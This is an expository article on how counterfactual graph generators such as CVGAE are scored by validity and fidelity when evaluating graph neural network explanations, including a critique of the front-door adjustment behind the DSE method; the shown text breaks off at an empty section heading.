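# Validity and fidelity metrics for counterfactual generators

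## Why does a counterfactual generator need to be scored at all?

In research on explaining neural networks, a counterfactual generator is a model that takes a fragment of an input and fills in the rest, so that the result resembles the data the fragment came from. Researchers use these generators to test explanations. When an explanation method identifies one part of an input as the reason for a classifier's prediction, a researcher can keep that part, have the generator fill in the rest in many different ways, and run the classifier on the completed inputs. If the prediction stays the same, the part was probably important. But a bad generator can make a good explanation look worthless or a worthless one look good. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, built a generator of this kind for graph data and proposed two scores for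 judging it, validity and fidelity.

### Graphs, classifiers and explanations

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. The atoms and bonds of a molecule form a graph, and so do the words of a sentence and the relations between them. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input. In each layer, every node receives messages from its neighbours and uses them to update its list of numbers. After the last layer, the network pools these lists into a single description of the whole graph, which a graph classifier turns into one probability per class. The target model is the trained classifier whose predictions need explaining, and f_y(G) is the probability it gives class y on the graph G.

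In one example, a graph consists of a random tree with a "house" attached, which is a square of four nodes with a fifth node on top as the roof. The target model classifies graphs by which of three small fixed patterns, called motifs, they contain, and it predicts "house" for this one. An explanation method, or explainer, tries to find the part of the graph that drove the prediction. *GNNExplainer* (Ying et al., 2019), which introduced one of the best-known explainers, defined an explanation as a small subgraph of everything the network uses for its prediction. The explanatory subgraphs of Wu and colleagues, written G_s, likewise consist of some of the edges and the nodes at their ends. In their experiments, each explainer ranks the edges by importance, and the top 15 or 20 percent become the explanation.

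A perfect explainer would return the edges of the house here and none from the tree. Whoever built the data knows this because the house motif decides the label. A part of the input that is known in this way to determine the class is called a ground-truth explanation, written G_s+. When researchers have one, they can count how many of the explainer's edges are correct. Most real datasets don't include one, so researchers need a test that relies only on the target model.

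### Removal-based evaluation

The usual test of that sort is removal-based evaluation, which Wu and colleagues break down into three steps:

1. Divide the graph into the explanatory subgraph and everything else.
2. Feed the subgraph alone to the target model and discard the rest.
3. Read off the probability of the class under explanation.

That probability is the subgraph's importance, written Imp. A high value counts as a sign that the subgraph holds the information the model needed. The reverse test deletes the explanation, keeps the rest, and checks whether the probability drops. Tests of this kind are common. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations, and 75 of them perturb an input in the order its explanation suggests and measure how the prediction changes. Only comparison with ground truth was more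 common, with 119 publications.

The removal test fails badly on the tree with the house. Wu and colleagues show a real case in which the target model classifies the full graph as "house". Given only the house, which is the true explanation, the model assigns "house" a probability of 0.21. Given a different subgraph with less of the distinguishing structure, it assigns 0.70. A researcher relying on removal would therefore prefer the worse explanation.

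The likely reason is that the model never saw a house on its own during training, since every house in the training data was attached to a tree. An isolated motif is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from, and training did not determine what the model should output for it. Cutting a graph down also changes its size and the number of neighbours its nodes have. In chemistry the problem can be worse, because removing atoms or bonds may break the valency rules, which limit how many bonds an atom can form, and leave a fragment that could not exist as a molecule.

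The model probably relies on the house, despite the low probability of 0.21. The tree is random and the motif type is the label, so a classifier that gets nearly all graphs right must be using the motif, or something closely tied to it such as the number of edges it adds. But removal cannot distinguish a model that ignores the motif from one that fails to recognise it without a tree attached, because either could produce a low probability.

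Two further observations by Wu and colleagues point to the missing surroundings as the cause. They varied how many of the motif's edges they fed to the model in three graphs from the same dataset. The probability stayed at 100 percent for one graph and at 0 percent for the other two, however many edges they included. They also found that the model labelled many kinds of cut-out subgraphs "cycle", which is another of the three motifs. As a result, explainers of very different quality received removal-based scores of about 33 percent, roughly what a constant answer would get if the three classes are equally common.

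### Three datasets, and what counts as ground truth

The tree-and-house graphs come from TR3, one of three datasets Wu and colleagues used to test their generator. TR3 contains 3,000 synthetic graphs, each a random tree joined to a house, cycle or crane motif. The motif type is the label, and the motif itself is the ground-truth explanation.

The second dataset, MNIST superpixels, consists of 70,000 images of handwritten digits converted into graphs. Each image is divided into 75 patches, called superpixels, and each patch becomes a node. There are ten classes, one per digit. Here the ground truth is the subgraph that forms the digit. This ground truth comes from human knowledge, because a person would point to the pen stroke.

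Graph-SST2 consists of sentences from film reviews, labelled by sentiment. Hao Yuan and colleagues built it for their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020). Each word is a node, edges represent relations between words, and each node starts with 768 numbers from BERT, a pre-trained language model. Yuan and colleagues did not fine-tune BERT on the sentiment task, because fine-tuning might have encoded the label in the word vectors, so that the graph structure added little. A reader can often say which words make a review negative, but no subgraph in the dataset is marked as the ground-truth explanation.

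"Ground truth" is a slightly loose term even for the other two datasets. Wu and colleagues concede that these subgraphs may not match the model's decision process exactly, but argue that they hold enough information about the class to serve as a reference. Dembinsky and colleagues are more sceptical about human-annotated explanations in general, because the reasons for a model's prediction need not be the ones a person would give. This worry applies more to the digits than to TR3, because a classifier might well tell a 1 from a 7 by the empty background, which the digit subgraph leaves out.

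With the ground truth fixed, Wu and colleagues could measure how much removing the rest of the graph lowers the score across whole datasets. Average importance falls from 0.958 for full graphs to 0.438 for the ground-truth explanations alone on TR3, and from 0.982 to 0.408 on MNIST superpixels. So a perfect explanation loses more than half of the score just because the rest of the graph is gone. On TR3, the remaining score is not far above the one in three expected from guessing. The full-graph values match the reported accuracies of the two classifiers to three decimals, so they may be shares of correctly classified graphs rather than average probabilities. The drop is about equally serious either way. On MNIST superpixels, some of it may reflect a real loss of information, if the background carries any, but on TR3 the rest of the graph has little information to lose.

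Later papers still report this problem. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version that arises even before any edges are deleted, because many explainers produce graphs with fractional edge weights, while the target model was trained on edges that were either present or absent. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) presents a method for finding changes to a graph that alter its class, and reports that the method reduces out-of-distribution effects but doesn't stop them from influencing the classifier.

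In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out that removing an edge can mean either deleting it and letting the network recompute everything that depends on it, or keeping it and blocking only the message it carries. If a node averages over three neighbours and loses two of them, deletion raises the remaining neighbour's weight from 1/3 to 1, while blocking leaves it at 1/3. The researchers ranked edges with each procedure and scored each ranking with both procedures. For the two network types in which the procedures can differ, the comparison between the rankings depended on the scoring procedure in 10 of the 11 combinations of dataset and network that they could report.

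### Completing the subgraph first

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to give the target model complete graphs instead of fragments. A generator takes the explanatory subgraph and produces many complete graphs that contain it. Each of these is a surrogate, written G_s*. The target model predicts on the surrogates, and the average probability across them replaces the probability on the bare subgraph. They call the method Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation (DSE). The generator they built for it, CVGAE, is a conditional variational graph auto-encoder.

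One of their examples is a Graph-SST2 sentence that the target model classifies as negative. The explanation highlights "weak" and the link from "n't" to "funny", a choice most readers would accept. On its own, this subgraph gets an importance of only 0.385, possibly because the words are sparse or disconnected. After the generator completes it in 50 different ways, the importance is 0.913.

The justification for this step is causal. The shift between full graphs and subgraphs affects both which subgraph the explainer selects and what the target model does with it. The shift is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together even where neither influences the other. It can't be measured, so it can't be corrected for directly. Front-door adjustment instead traces the effect through an intermediate step, from the subgraph to its surrogates and from the surrogates to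 the prediction. This is guaranteed to work only if the generator produces surrogates that contain the subgraph, preserve its information about the class, and follow the distribution of the real data.

Other researchers have tried to avoid completion. Some retrain or fine-tune the target model on cut-down graphs, so that such graphs are no longer outside its training distribution. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train new models that concentrate on the parts an explainer selected and test how well they perform on shifted data. Dembinsky and colleagues note that retraining can alter the model in uncontrolled ways, so with these approaches the test may no longer concern the model that needed explaining. Completion leaves the target model unchanged but adds a second model that the researcher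 must also trust.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, give an example of how this trust can fail. In a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, every molecule with a chlorine group, which doesn't cause mutations, also has an amino group, which does. If an explainer wrongly picks out the chlorine, a generator trained on these molecules will tend to add an amino group, because the two usually occur together. The target model then correctly predicts "mutagenic", which makes the chlorine look like the cause.

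The generator in this example meets the standard of realism, since the completed molecule is the sort the dataset contains. An unrealistic completion brings back the out-of-distribution problem, but a realistic one can add the evidence the explanation lacked. The final importance score looks the same whether the evidence came from the explanation or from the completion. The jump from 0.385 to 0.913 in the film review has the same ambiguity. The highlighted words may have been enough to settle the sentiment, or the generator may have tended to produce negative graphs.

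Fang and colleagues prefer to hold the explanation fixed, perturb the rest of the graph at random, and give less weight to perturbed graphs that look unlike the data. But identifying those graphs requires another trained generative model. Their simplified version drops that model and keeps the perturbations small instead, though a few of the resulting graphs may be out-of-distribution.

If an explanation's score depends on a generator's output, the generator has to be checked separately. Validity is the average importance of the surrogates minus the average importance of the ground-truth explanations they complete, so a higher value means that filling in the graph restored more of what removal took away. Graph-SST2 has no ground-truth explanations, so Wu and colleagues instead measure how typical the completed graphs look. Fidelity starts from random subgraphs and needs only the original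 graph and the target model. It is the average squared difference between the model's prediction on the original graph and its mean prediction on the surrogates, and lower is better.

### Other meanings of the names

Other papers use "validity" and "fidelity" with different meanings. In most work on counterfactual explanations, a counterfactual is an altered input that receives a different prediction, and validity is the share of generated counterfactuals that achieve this. Dembinsky and colleagues describe validity this way, and the benchmark *CEL* (2026) also uses the success rate in reaching the target prediction. Wu and colleagues' validity does not require a change of class, and a good surrogate of a house graph should still be a house graph. Fidelity often means agreement between a simple, readable model and the complex model it imitates, and the simple model is then called a "surrogate".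 *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a related way, for how well measurements on one language model predict those on another. For Di Mauro and colleagues, deletion fidelity is the change in a model's output as the top-ranked edges are removed. In the work on DSE, a surrogate is always a completed input, not a model.

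## How does the generator turn part of an input into a full one?

CVGAE, the generator that Wu and colleagues built for DSE, is a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that list. In the variational version, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over such lists, so a researcher can draw several and decode each into a different result. CVGAE does this for graphs, and every result must contain the explanatory subgraph.

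### Encoder and decoder

Suppose the input is a graph from TR3, a random tree with a house attached, and the explanation is the house. CVGAE's encoder, a three-layer graph neural network, processes the full graph G and the subgraph G_s separately. Each pass gives every node a set of means and standard deviations. CVGAE concatenates the two sets, so half of a node's distribution describes its place in the full graph and half describes its place in the subgraph. It then draws the node's latent vector, z_i, from a normal distribution with those means and standard deviations.

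The decoder works on pairs of nodes. It joins the vectors of nodes i and j end to end, passes them through a small two-layer network f_A, and outputs the probability that an edge connects them:

p(A_ij = 1 | z_i, z_j) = f_A([z_i, z_j])

A_ij is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. The generator draws the missing edges with these probabilities and adds them to the explanatory subgraph to produce a surrogate, which may contain edges that the original graph didn't have. Once the vectors are drawn, each edge is drawn independently, so edges that belong together can be correlated only through the vectors. If the four sides of a square each have a probability of 0.9, all four appear in only about 66 percent of surrogates.

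### What the training losses are for

For each batch of 256 graphs, the training algorithm removes a random share of each graph's edges, gives the encoder both the partial and the complete versions, and has the decoder predict the missing edges. It then uses three losses to train the generator.

The reconstruction loss is high when the decoder gives the true missing edges a low probability. It also penalizes node distributions that stray from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much detail about a particular graph the vectors can carry. Wu and colleagues multiply this penalty by 0.0001, so unless the two terms differ greatly in scale, the limit is loose and the encoder can pass a lot of detail about the full graph to the decoder.

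The contrastive loss uses the class labels. It combines each graph's node vectors into one description and compares these descriptions within the batch. The loss falls as descriptions become more similar within a class and less similar between classes. This is meant to give the decoder the patterns typical of each class, so that it completes part of a house graph as a house graph.

The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator, a separate network trained alongside the generator. Given a graph and its class label, the discriminator scores how realistic the graph is. It scores the graph as a whole, whereas the reconstruction loss treats edges one at a time. The discriminator learns to score real graphs high and surrogates low, while the generator learns to produce surrogates that score high. A penalty keeps the discriminator's slope close to 1, so that a small improvement in a surrogate raises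 its score by a small amount. When Wu and colleagues removed either the contrastive loss or the slope penalty, validity and fidelity both got worse on all three datasets.

The generator may be trained on fuller inputs than it later has to complete. The masking ratio in training is 0.3 on TR3 and 0.6 on the other two datasets. If this is the share of edges removed, the generator trains on inputs that keep 70 or 40 percent of their edges, while the explanations it later completes contain only 15 or 20 percent.

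### Drawing surrogates, and what they can contain

Wu and colleagues freeze the trained generator before they score any explanations. They drew 50 surrogates for the negative film review, whose importance rose from 0.385 to 0.913. With that many independent draws, the standard error can't be much above 0.04, so sampling noise doesn't explain the rise. But more draws would not remove a bias in the generator. The procedure takes little time. Fang and colleagues measured 1.6 to 2.1 milliseconds per graph for DSE, although that is about 15 times as long as the removal test takes.

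Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, because the training data are limited, the generator reflects only the graphs it has observed and produces some ungrammatical sentences. They also acknowledge that when it builds a surrogate, it can add edges between the nodes of the explanatory subgraph but cannot add new nodes.

Taken literally, the restriction on nodes would let the generator add at most four edges to a house in TR3, because a house has six edges and its five nodes allow at most ten. The generator could never attach a tree, so the surrogate would still look nothing like the training data. However, the formulas for the encoder and decoder cover every node of the full graph. If the implementation keeps the unselected nodes as isolated points, the generator can rebuild a tree from them, but no surrogate can have more nodes than the original.

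The same uncertainty affects the film review, because CVGAE generates edges but no words. If the surrogate keeps the words that the explanation left out, those words may account for much of the rise to 0.913. If it drops them, the rise comes entirely from new edges among the selected words. That would be better evidence for the explanation, though the surrogates would be less like real reviews.

### The simpler generators used for comparison

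Wu and colleagues compare CVGAE with three other generators. One fills in graphs at random, which gives a rough idea of how much a score improves just because the target model receives more edges.

Another is VGAE, the variational graph autoencoder that Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in 2016. Its decoder is simpler than CVGAE's. In Fang and colleagues' equations, the probability of an edge is the logistic function of the inner product of the two node vectors, so nodes whose vectors point in similar directions tend to be linked. Standard VGAE is trained with a reconstruction loss and the penalty toward a normal distribution, but without class labels or a discriminator.

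ARGVA adds to VGAE an adversarial discriminator that compares latent vectors with draws from a normal distribution. CVGAE's discriminator instead compares finished graphs with real ones.

CVGAE therefore differs from these baselines in its decoder, its use of labels and its discriminator. Wu and colleagues also don't say whether the baselines received the full graph. If the baselines received only the subgraph, CVGAE had information about the right answer that they lacked.

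### The front-door adjustment

The causal argument for DSE relies on the front-door adjustment, which Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, introduced.

The standard example is smoking and lung cancer. Suppose some genes make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Comparing smokers with non-smokers would then mix the effect of smoking with the effect of the genes, and nobody has measured the genes. But if smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the genes affect tar only through smoking, a researcher can work in two steps. The first is to measure how smoking changes tar. The second is to measure how tar changes the risk of cancer among people with the same smoking habits. Chaining the two gives the effect of smoking:

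P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

Here x is smoking, m is tar and y is cancer. The expression do(x) means setting x by intervention instead of observing it. The inner sum holds tar fixed and averages the risk over smokers and non-smokers in their population proportions, which removes the influence of the genes.

A back-door path is a route between two variables that starts with an arrow pointing into the first one. It can make the two variables correlate even if the first has no effect on the second. Jeong, Tian and Bareinboim (2022), in *Finding and Listing Front-door Adjustment Sets*, state the conditions for the formula:

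- The mediator (tar) intercepts every causal path from the treatment (smoking) to the outcome (cancer).
- No back-door path from the treatment to the mediator is open.
- The treatment blocks every back-door path from the mediator to the outcome.

*An expanded version of the front door criterion* (2024) adds that each combination of treatment and mediator must have a positive probability. If no smokers had little tar, for example, nobody could estimate the risk for that combination. These requirements are demanding, and *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) notes that empirical researchers have rarely used the method.

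In DSE the explanatory subgraph is the treatment, the surrogate is the mediator and the target model's prediction is the outcome. The hidden confounder is the distribution shift, D, which Wu and colleagues define as a bundle of the training distribution, the trained weights and the explainer. With these substitutions the formula becomes:

P(Y | do(G_s)) = Σ_{G_s*} P(G_s* | G_s) Σ_{G_s′} P(Y | G_s*, G_s′) P(G_s′)

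The outer sum runs over the surrogates that could complete the subgraph, and the inner sum over all the subgraphs that an explanation might consist of.

### Does the adjustment change the score?

The inner sum matters for smoking because two people with the same amount of tar can face different risks, and their smoking habits carry information about their genes. The target model is different. It receives the surrogate and nothing else, so its output is the same whichever subgraph the surrogate came from. P(Y = y | G_s*, G_s′) is therefore just f_y(G_s*), which doesn't depend on G_s′. It moves outside the inner sum, the remaining probabilities add up to 1, and the formula reduces to:

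Imp(G_s) = Σ_{G_s*} P(G_s* | G_s) f_y(G_s*)

This is the plain average prediction over the surrogates. A figure caption in the paper by Wu and colleagues also describes the DSE score as the average probability over surrogates.

In Appendix B they nevertheless claim a difference from FIDO, an earlier method for images that also averages over completed inputs. They argue that FIDO's average is biased because it doesn't multiply each subgraph's contribution by P(G_s′) / P(G_s′ | G_s*), the subgraph's overall probability divided by its probability given the surrogate. This correction changes how much each subgraph contributes but not the total. For example, suppose the model gives a surrogate a probability of 0.9, and the surrogate could have come from subgraph A or B, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A and B each have an overall probability of 0.5. Without the correction, the contributions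 are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which add up to 0.9. With it, both contributions are 0.45, and the total is still 0.9.

The correction also requires dividing by zero. Every surrogate contains the subgraph it came from, so P(G_s′ | G_s*) is 0 whenever the subgraph has an edge that the surrogate lacks. This breaks the requirement that every combination be possible. Skipping the impossible subgraphs without rescaling would shrink the predictions. If only one subgraph in fifty fitted a surrogate, a prediction of 0.9 would fall to 0.018. The reported importance of 0.913 makes it very unlikely that Wu and colleagues computed the score that way.

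D includes the target model's weights, but DSE evaluates one trained model, so the weights never vary and can't be a confounder. They could justify the adjustment if the evaluation mixed many models with different weights, because predictions on the same surrogate would then vary and the subgraph might carry information about which model was in use.

The same reasoning applies to the removal test. When the target model gives the bare house a probability of 0.21, that is exactly the effect of feeding the model a bare house, with no confounding to remove. But researchers want to know how the model treats full graphs that contain a house. Completing the graph addresses that question only if the surrogates come from the right distribution, and the front-door formula doesn't protect against a bad generator.

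### An encoder that receives the full graph

The formula requires the subgraph to be the only direct cause of the surrogate, and Wu and colleagues state that it is. But CVGAE's encoder also receives the full graph, so the full graph influences the surrogate too. Because the full graph also determines which subgraphs are available, there is an open back-door path, G_s ← G → G_s*, from the treatment (the subgraph) to the mediator (the surrogate). The front-door conditions forbid such a path.

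The extra arrow also breaks the requirement that the treatment block every back-door path from the mediator to the outcome. On the path G_s* ← G → G_s ← D → Y, two arrows point into the subgraph G_s, so holding it fixed opens the path instead of closing it. This violation has no practical effect as long as the target model is fixed, because D then adds no variation to the prediction. The back-door path through the full graph, however, does have a practical effect.

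*Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) gives a case where the front-door formula is correct even though the chosen variables fail the criterion. For CVGAE, the result can be checked directly. Suppose an explainer wrongly selects a piece of the random tree from a house graph, and the same piece could occur in a cycle or crane graph. If the classes are equally common, a generator that receives only this piece should add each motif about a third of the time, and a good classifier would give "house" an average probability of about one in three. A generator that also receives the full graph can add a house every time. The average could then approach 1, and a piece of tree with no information about the class would look like an excellent explanation. The contrastive loss may strengthen this effect, since it trains the vectors to encode the class.

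The target model's predictions on CVGAE's surrogates remain well below those on the original graphs, so the surrogates aren't perfect copies. But even an imperfect copy can raise the score of a poor explanation.

The evaluation cannot use a front-door analysis that adjusts for the full graph if the explainer always returns the same subgraph for that graph. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) describes this kind of analysis, in which all the conditions hold given some observed variables. It requires each treatment, here the subgraph, to remain possible once those variables are known. Choosing subgraphs at random would restore the variation, but the full graph already contains everything in the subgraph, so the generator's output would probably depend little on which subgraph it received.

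The problem is at least as serious for the deletion version of DSE, which Wu and colleagues outline in an appendix. In this version, the researcher deletes the explanation, completes what is left, and checks how far the prediction falls. An encoder that still receives the deleted part can help the decoder restore it, so that deleting a crucial part appears to have no effect.

Variational autoencoders that complete partial inputs commonly avoid this by using the full-input encoder only during training. CVGAE could do something similar by replacing the half of each node vector that describes the full graph with random draws from a standard normal distribution. Wu and colleagues do not describe doing this. Because the training penalty is weak, the decoder might also have been trained on few vectors like these.

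No one seems to have published a reply to either the cancelled sum or the extra path. Fang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on DSE, don't discuss the front-door argument in the main text of their critique.

### Filling in images, text and tables

*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) had already offered a solution to the encoder problem for tables when DSE appeared. The paper computes Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features according to how much each adds when it joins different subsets of the others. This requires a prediction for every subset, and the usual approach fills in the missing features with values from another randomly chosen row, which can produce a combination that never occurs in real data.

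Frye and colleagues' generator has an ordinary encoder, a masked encoder and a decoder. The ordinary encoder receives the complete row, while the masked encoder receives only the known features, with −1 in place of each missing one. During training, a penalty pushes the masked encoder's distribution toward the ordinary encoder's. To fill in a row, they use only the masked encoder and the decoder, so the missing values can't leak into the completion. They then take the plain average of the model's predictions, with no front-door adjustment.

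One experiment tested realistic filling on artificial data whose distribution was known exactly. Each data point had 20 features, and in outliers the first five broke the usual pattern. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the highest Shapley values. When missing features were filled with values from random rows, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Sampling from the correct distribution made errors far rarer. A learned generator only approximates that distribution, so it may not do as well.

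Frye and colleagues also avoided using a generator by training a network to predict the average directly from the partial input. This took roughly a tenth as many runs of the target model. Because the DSE score is also a plain average, the same approach could in principle work for graphs. But the network must be retrained for every target model, and it produces no completed inputs for a person to inspect.

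In image research, early methods filled removed regions with blur or random colours, which made the picture look unnatural. FIDO, which Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues published in 2019, fills them with plausible content from a generative model, and searches for the region whose replacement changes the classifier's output most. For text, Siwon Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalization in 2020. A language model generates candidate words for a given position, and the method averages the classifier's predictions over them, weighted by how likely each word is. Both methods fill a gap from its surroundings, without access to the content they replace. They can also introduce new content, while CVGAE can only rearrange the links between existing nodes.

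More powerful generators have since become common in the neighbouring area of counterfactual explanation. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2024 survey by Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, covers variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or other data step by step. These methods alter inputs to change the predicted class and don't complete fragments. Most of the work surveyed concerns images, and the survey lists graphs among the areas that need further research. *GIN-Graph* (2025) generates graphs with an adversarial network, but it creates whole graphs that a classifier assigns to a chosen class, without starting from a given fragment. A diffusion model for DSE would have to keep the explanatory edges fixed while generating the others, and it too would have to work without access to the removed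 part.

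## What does the validity score measure?

Validity compares the target model's output on a ground-truth explanation before and after the generator completes it. Wu and colleagues define it as:

VAL = E_G[Imp(G_s*) − Imp(G_s+)]

Imp(G_s+) is the importance of the bare ground-truth explanation, Imp(G_s*) is the average importance of its surrogates, and E_G averages the difference over the graphs in the dataset.

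The reasoning starts from the assumption that a ground-truth explanation contains everything in the graph that distinguishes its class. If it does, a low probability on the bare house must come from the house looking unlike the training data, not from missing evidence, and a realistic completion should restore a high probability.

The bare house in the TR3 graph received a probability of 0.21. If the generator completes it in four ways, and the model gives these surrogates probabilities of 0.90, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.40 for "house", their average is 0.65 and the graph contributes 0.65 − 0.21 = 0.44. If a second graph contains a cycle, and the model already gives the bare cycle a probability of 1.00, completion can't raise it. If the surrogates for that graph average 0.90, it contributes −0.10, and validity, the average over the two graphs, is 0.17. A modest score can therefore combine a large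 improvement on some graphs with a loss on others.

### Scores on TR3 and MNIST superpixels

Wu and colleagues report validity for CVGAE and the three simpler generators, averaged over five runs. The table also shows the share of the gap closed, which is validity divided by the difference in importance between full graphs and ground-truth explanations alone. That difference is 0.520 on TR3 and 0.574 on MNIST superpixels.

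| Generator | TR3: surrogate importance | TR3: VAL | TR3: gap closed | MNIST: surrogate importance | MNIST: VAL | MNIST: gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.451 | 0.013 | 2.5% | 0.448 | 0.040 | 7% |
| VGAE | 0.469 | 0.031 | 6% | 0.205 | −0.203 | −35% |
| ARGVA | 0.392 | 0.061 (printed) | 12% (from printed VAL) | 0.466 | 0.058 | 10% |
| CVGAE | 0.603 | 0.165 | 32% | 0.552 | 0.144 | 25% |

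CVGAE has the highest validity on both datasets, but it closes less than half of the gap, even though its encoder receives the full graph. One possible reason is that the generator may be unable to add new nodes.

Random completion gains almost nothing on TR3, so extra edges alone don't help much there. On MNIST superpixels, VGAE does worse than no completion. Its surrogates have half the importance of the bare digits, so its added edges must have misled the classifier more than the missing background did. Wu and colleagues don't report the spread across the five runs, so small differences, such as that between 0.013 and 0.031, may be noise.

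Much of CVGAE's lead depends on the contrastive loss, which uses the class labels. Without this loss, validity falls from 0.165 to 0.068 on TR3 and from 0.144 to 0.038 on MNIST superpixels, slightly below random completion. Without the penalty on the discriminator's slope, the scores are 0.035 and 0.078. Given the effect of the contrastive loss, some of the gain may come from class evidence in the filled-in part.

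Seven of the eight validity scores in the table exactly equal the surrogate importance minus the importance of the bare explanations, which is 0.438 on TR3 and 0.408 on MNIST superpixels. The exception is ARGVA on TR3, where 0.392 − 0.438 gives −0.046 but the paper reports 0.061. If the surrogate importance is right, ARGVA made the predictions worse and ranks last on this dataset. If the validity score is right, the importance should be 0.499 and ARGVA ranks second. CVGAE ranks first in both cases. The fidelity scores are weak evidence for the second reading, because they also rank ARGVA second on TR3.

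### The target is the importance of the full graph

Wu and colleagues treat higher validity as better and define it without an upper limit. Elsewhere they call the importance of the full graphs the "target importance". A short argument shows why this is the right target.

Imagine a perfect generator for TR3, which produces each possible completion of a motif exactly as often as it occurs in the real data. Someone draws a graph from the dataset, keeps only its motif and has this generator complete it. Repeating the procedure gives the same mix of graphs as drawing from the dataset directly. The motif determines the label, so each completed graph also keeps its original label. The model's average probability for the correct class must then be the same on surrogates as on real graphs:

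E[Imp(G_s*)] = E[Imp(G)]

A perfect generator's validity is therefore E[Imp(G)] − E[Imp(G_s+)], or 0.958 − 0.438 = 0.520 on TR3. The same calculation for MNIST superpixels gives 0.982 − 0.408 = 0.574, assuming that the digit subgraph fixes the label. Individual surrogates can score higher or lower than the graphs they came from, as long as the averages agree.

This generator already exists for TR3. The program that built the dataset attaches random trees to motifs, so a researcher could run it again on each motif and check that the target is correct.

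A generator that exceeds the target makes graphs that are easier to classify than real ones. For instance, it might attach the same small, tidy tree to every house. On the two datasets, a generator can exceed the target only slightly, because validity is at most 0.562 on TR3 and 0.592 on MNIST superpixels even if every surrogate receives a probability of 1. The excess could be much larger with a weaker classifier. If full graphs had an average importance of only 0.70, a generator could exceed the target by up to 0.30, all of which would count as an improvement under the definition.

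The gap also depends on the target model. Imp(G_s+) doesn't involve the generator, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of generators on a dataset, but it strongly affects the size of their scores. If the classifier already performs well on isolated motifs, there is little to restore, and even an excellent generator would have a validity near zero. The fraction of the gap that a generator closes is easier to compare across datasets, though it becomes unstable when the gap is small.

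### Probability or accuracy?

An appendix to the paper defines importance as the softmax probability of the explained class. But the full-graph averages match the classifiers' accuracies, which suggests that they may be accuracies instead.

The removal-based scores of the six explainers on MNIST superpixels also suggest that Wu and colleagues may have counted how often the model's top class was correct, at least for some of the averages. The scores are 17.6, 16.9, 17.0, 14.3, 22.2 and 32.2 percent. The table prints them to two decimals, but the second is always zero, while the DSE scores beside them include values such as 10.98 and 11.51. Percentages of 1,000 graphs would produce this pattern.

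If validity also used accuracy, the TR3 results would mean that the model classified 43.8 percent of bare motifs correctly, 60.3 percent of CVGAE's surrogates and 95.8 percent of full graphs. The target of 0.520 would stay the same, because the argument for it also holds for accuracy. But validity would then ignore any change in confidence that leaves the top class the same. Raising the probability of "house" from 0.55 to 0.95 would not change the score, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 could turn a wrong answer into a right one.

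### Does the target model use the ground truth?

The reasoning behind validity also assumes that the target model relies on the ground-truth explanation. Wu and colleagues claim only that this explanation contains enough information to identify the class, and a model can use something else in the graph instead if it works just as well.

A perfect generator would still reach the target in that case, since its surrogates reproduce everything about real graphs, including whatever the model relies on. An imperfect generator's score depends on how well it reproduces the feature the model uses, which may have little to do with the motif.

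Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found such a feature in three of four synthetic benchmarks. One of them, BA2Motif, resembles TR3, with a house or a five-node cycle attached to a random graph. The average degree (the average number of edges meeting at a node) is 2 in every cycle graph and 2.08 in every house graph. A classifier can therefore label every graph correctly by applying a single threshold to the average degree, without detecting the house.

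Fontanesi and colleagues trained three types of network on each benchmark, and all of them reached perfect accuracy. They then applied explainers and measured how well the highlighted nodes matched the planted motif, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On BA2Motif, Integrated Gradients, a widely used explainer, scored 1.0 for one network but 0.776 for another, a recursive network with mostly untrained weights. When the researchers used high-degree nodes as the reference instead of the motif, the recursive network's score rose to 1.0 and the other network's fell to 0.412. So the two networks seem to have used different rules, even though both classified perfectly. It is less clear which rule the third network used. The researchers group it with the networks that use the motif, but on BA2Motif the nodes that two explainers highlighted for it matched the high-degree nodes better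 than the motif.

A rule like this would change what validity measures. The average degrees of 2 and 2.08 fit graphs of 25 nodes with 25 and 26 edges, so a single edge separates the classes. A house has six edges, which leaves 20 for the generator to fill in. If it included each of the 20 with a probability of 0.95 and added no wrong ones, all 20 would appear in only about 36 percent of surrogates. In the rest, the average degree would be 2 or lower and the model would predict "cycle". The generator would therefore get a low validity score for missing edges, even though the house was intact and the graph looked almost right.

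TR3 probably allows the same shortcut for two of its three classes. A tree has one fewer edge than nodes. If a single edge joins the motif to the tree, a graph with a cycle has equal numbers of edges and nodes, and one with a house has one more edge than nodes. Whatever the size of the tree, the average degree is then exactly 2 for the cycle and slightly above 2 for the house. Nobody has shown that Wu and colleagues' classifier uses this difference, but its high accuracy doesn't rule it out.

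### Classes that need no evidence

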